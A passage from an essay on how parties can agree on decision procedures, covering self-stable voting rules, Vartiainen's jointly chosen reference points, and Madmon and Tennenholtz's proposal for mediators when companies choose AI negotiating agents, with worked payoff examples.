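A voting rule can be easier to change than to satisfy. In California, local school bonds needed two thirds of the vote until 2000, but voters could change that threshold by a simple majority. They lowered it to 55% with 53.4% of the vote, too little to pass a bond under either threshold.

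Under a unanimity rule, either of two agents can keep the existing procedure by vetoing any change. The rule therefore helps only if they already have a procedure. Barbera and Jackson say they are explaining which constitutions last, not why a society picks one over another.

### Choosing the rule and the reference point together

*Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen, 2007) addresses a different problem, the lack of a clear disagreement point (the payoffs agents get if they fail to agree). Two roommates who can't agree on household rules, for example, will go on living together, but nobody can say in advance what payoffs that will bring. Without those payoffs, they can't apply the Nash solution. They could negotiate a disagreement point first, but each would want one in their own favour.

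Vartiainen instead applies the same axioms to both choices. A solution s and a reference point r come as a pair, and versions of Nash's four axioms allow only the pairs that maximise

(s₁ − r₁) × (s₂ − r₂)

over all feasible s and r with s at least as good as r for both parties. Parties who accept the axioms therefore don't need a separate procedure for choosing the reference point.

The agents still need to agree on the axioms. Vartiainen shows that without the extended version of Nash's fourth axiom, an extended Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also becomes admissible. In the two-rule example, both extended rules choose (0, 0) as the reference point. The extended Nash rule then selects (5, 10) and the extended Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects (6.67, 6.67), so the agents face the same dispute as before. The chosen reference point r may also differ from what would happen without a deal, and a party that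 expects to do better than r can refuse.

### Mediators for the choice of agent

A third party can settle the procedure without either side having to persuade the other. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, a 2026 position paper from the Technion in Israel, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose a mediator for the stage when people choose the AI agents that will represent them. The mediator might limit the available models or tools, pay for certain choices, recommend a choice to each side, or control what information each side receives.

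In one of their examples, two companies choose a format for their agents' negotiations. The payoffs are (5, 3) if both choose free-form language, (3, 5) if both choose a structured format, and (−2, −2) if they choose differently. If the companies randomise as in the mixed equilibrium, each averages about 0.92. A mediator could raise that average to 4 by tossing a coin and recommending the same format to both. The mediator needs no power to enforce the recommendation, because a company that ignores it while the other follows it gets −2.

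The mediator could also promise 8 units to any company that chooses free-form language when the other doesn't. Each company would then choose it whatever it expected the other to do, so the mediator would never have to pay. But a similar promise could make both choose the structured format. Such promises guarantee agreement but don't settle which company gets the 5.

### Disputing the mediator

The coin toss treats the two companies alike, but other kinds of mediation can favour one side. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, the parties choose between expensive and cheap models, and one of them can also use a market-price tool that strengthens its bargaining position. Without mediation, each party's payoff is 3.90. If a platform bans the tool, the party that had it gets 3.85 and the other gets 4.62. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the party that loses its tool would oppose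 a mediator who planned to ban it.

Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge this concern and suggest that a mediator could be required to make every party better off. If payoffs are transferable, the party that gains from the ban could pay the other any amount between 0.05 and 0.72, and both would benefit. They would still have to agree on how to divide this surplus of 0.67, just as they can disagree about which SPI to use. Each would favour a mediator who proposed the payment it wanted.

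A platform with enough control can impose a rule. Madmon and Tennenholtz test this with data on how 13 language models performed when they bargained with each other. Restricting both sides to Google's Gemini models, with one older Gemini model excluded, raised their combined payoff by about 11%. When the older model was allowed, a second equilibrium appeared that was worse than no mediation. Recommending models and rewarding both sides for following the advice raised the combined payoff by about 30%, but the rewards cost about a third of that gain. The agents can't reopen these decisions, but the companies that choose a platform can, and so can developers whose models the platform excludes.

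### Agreeing before the dispute

As with bargaining rules and mechanisms, the usual reply is that parties can agree on a mediator or standard before they know whom it will favour. Barbera and Jackson's model supports this for the case where all voters are equally likely to favour a change. They then all prefer majority rule, even if that likelihood is 1% or 99%. Each voter expects to be on the larger side more often than the smaller, so each wants the larger side to win.

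But not knowing how a particular dispute will go isn't enough. The four cautious voters and the six who welcome change don't know how they will vote on any given issue, yet the cautious voters still want a quota of 8 and the others want a quota of 4. Similarly, a developer that mostly builds agents for buyers and one that mostly builds them for sellers will want different arbitrators, even if neither knows anything about the next negotiation.

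An early agreement also has to survive once the parties learn more. Barbera and Jackson point out that voters could choose a rule before they know even their own tendencies, but that the rule would last only if it was self-stable once they did. Developers could protect a standard by requiring everyone's consent to change it, but a developer whose agents benefit from a mistake in the standard could then block its correction.
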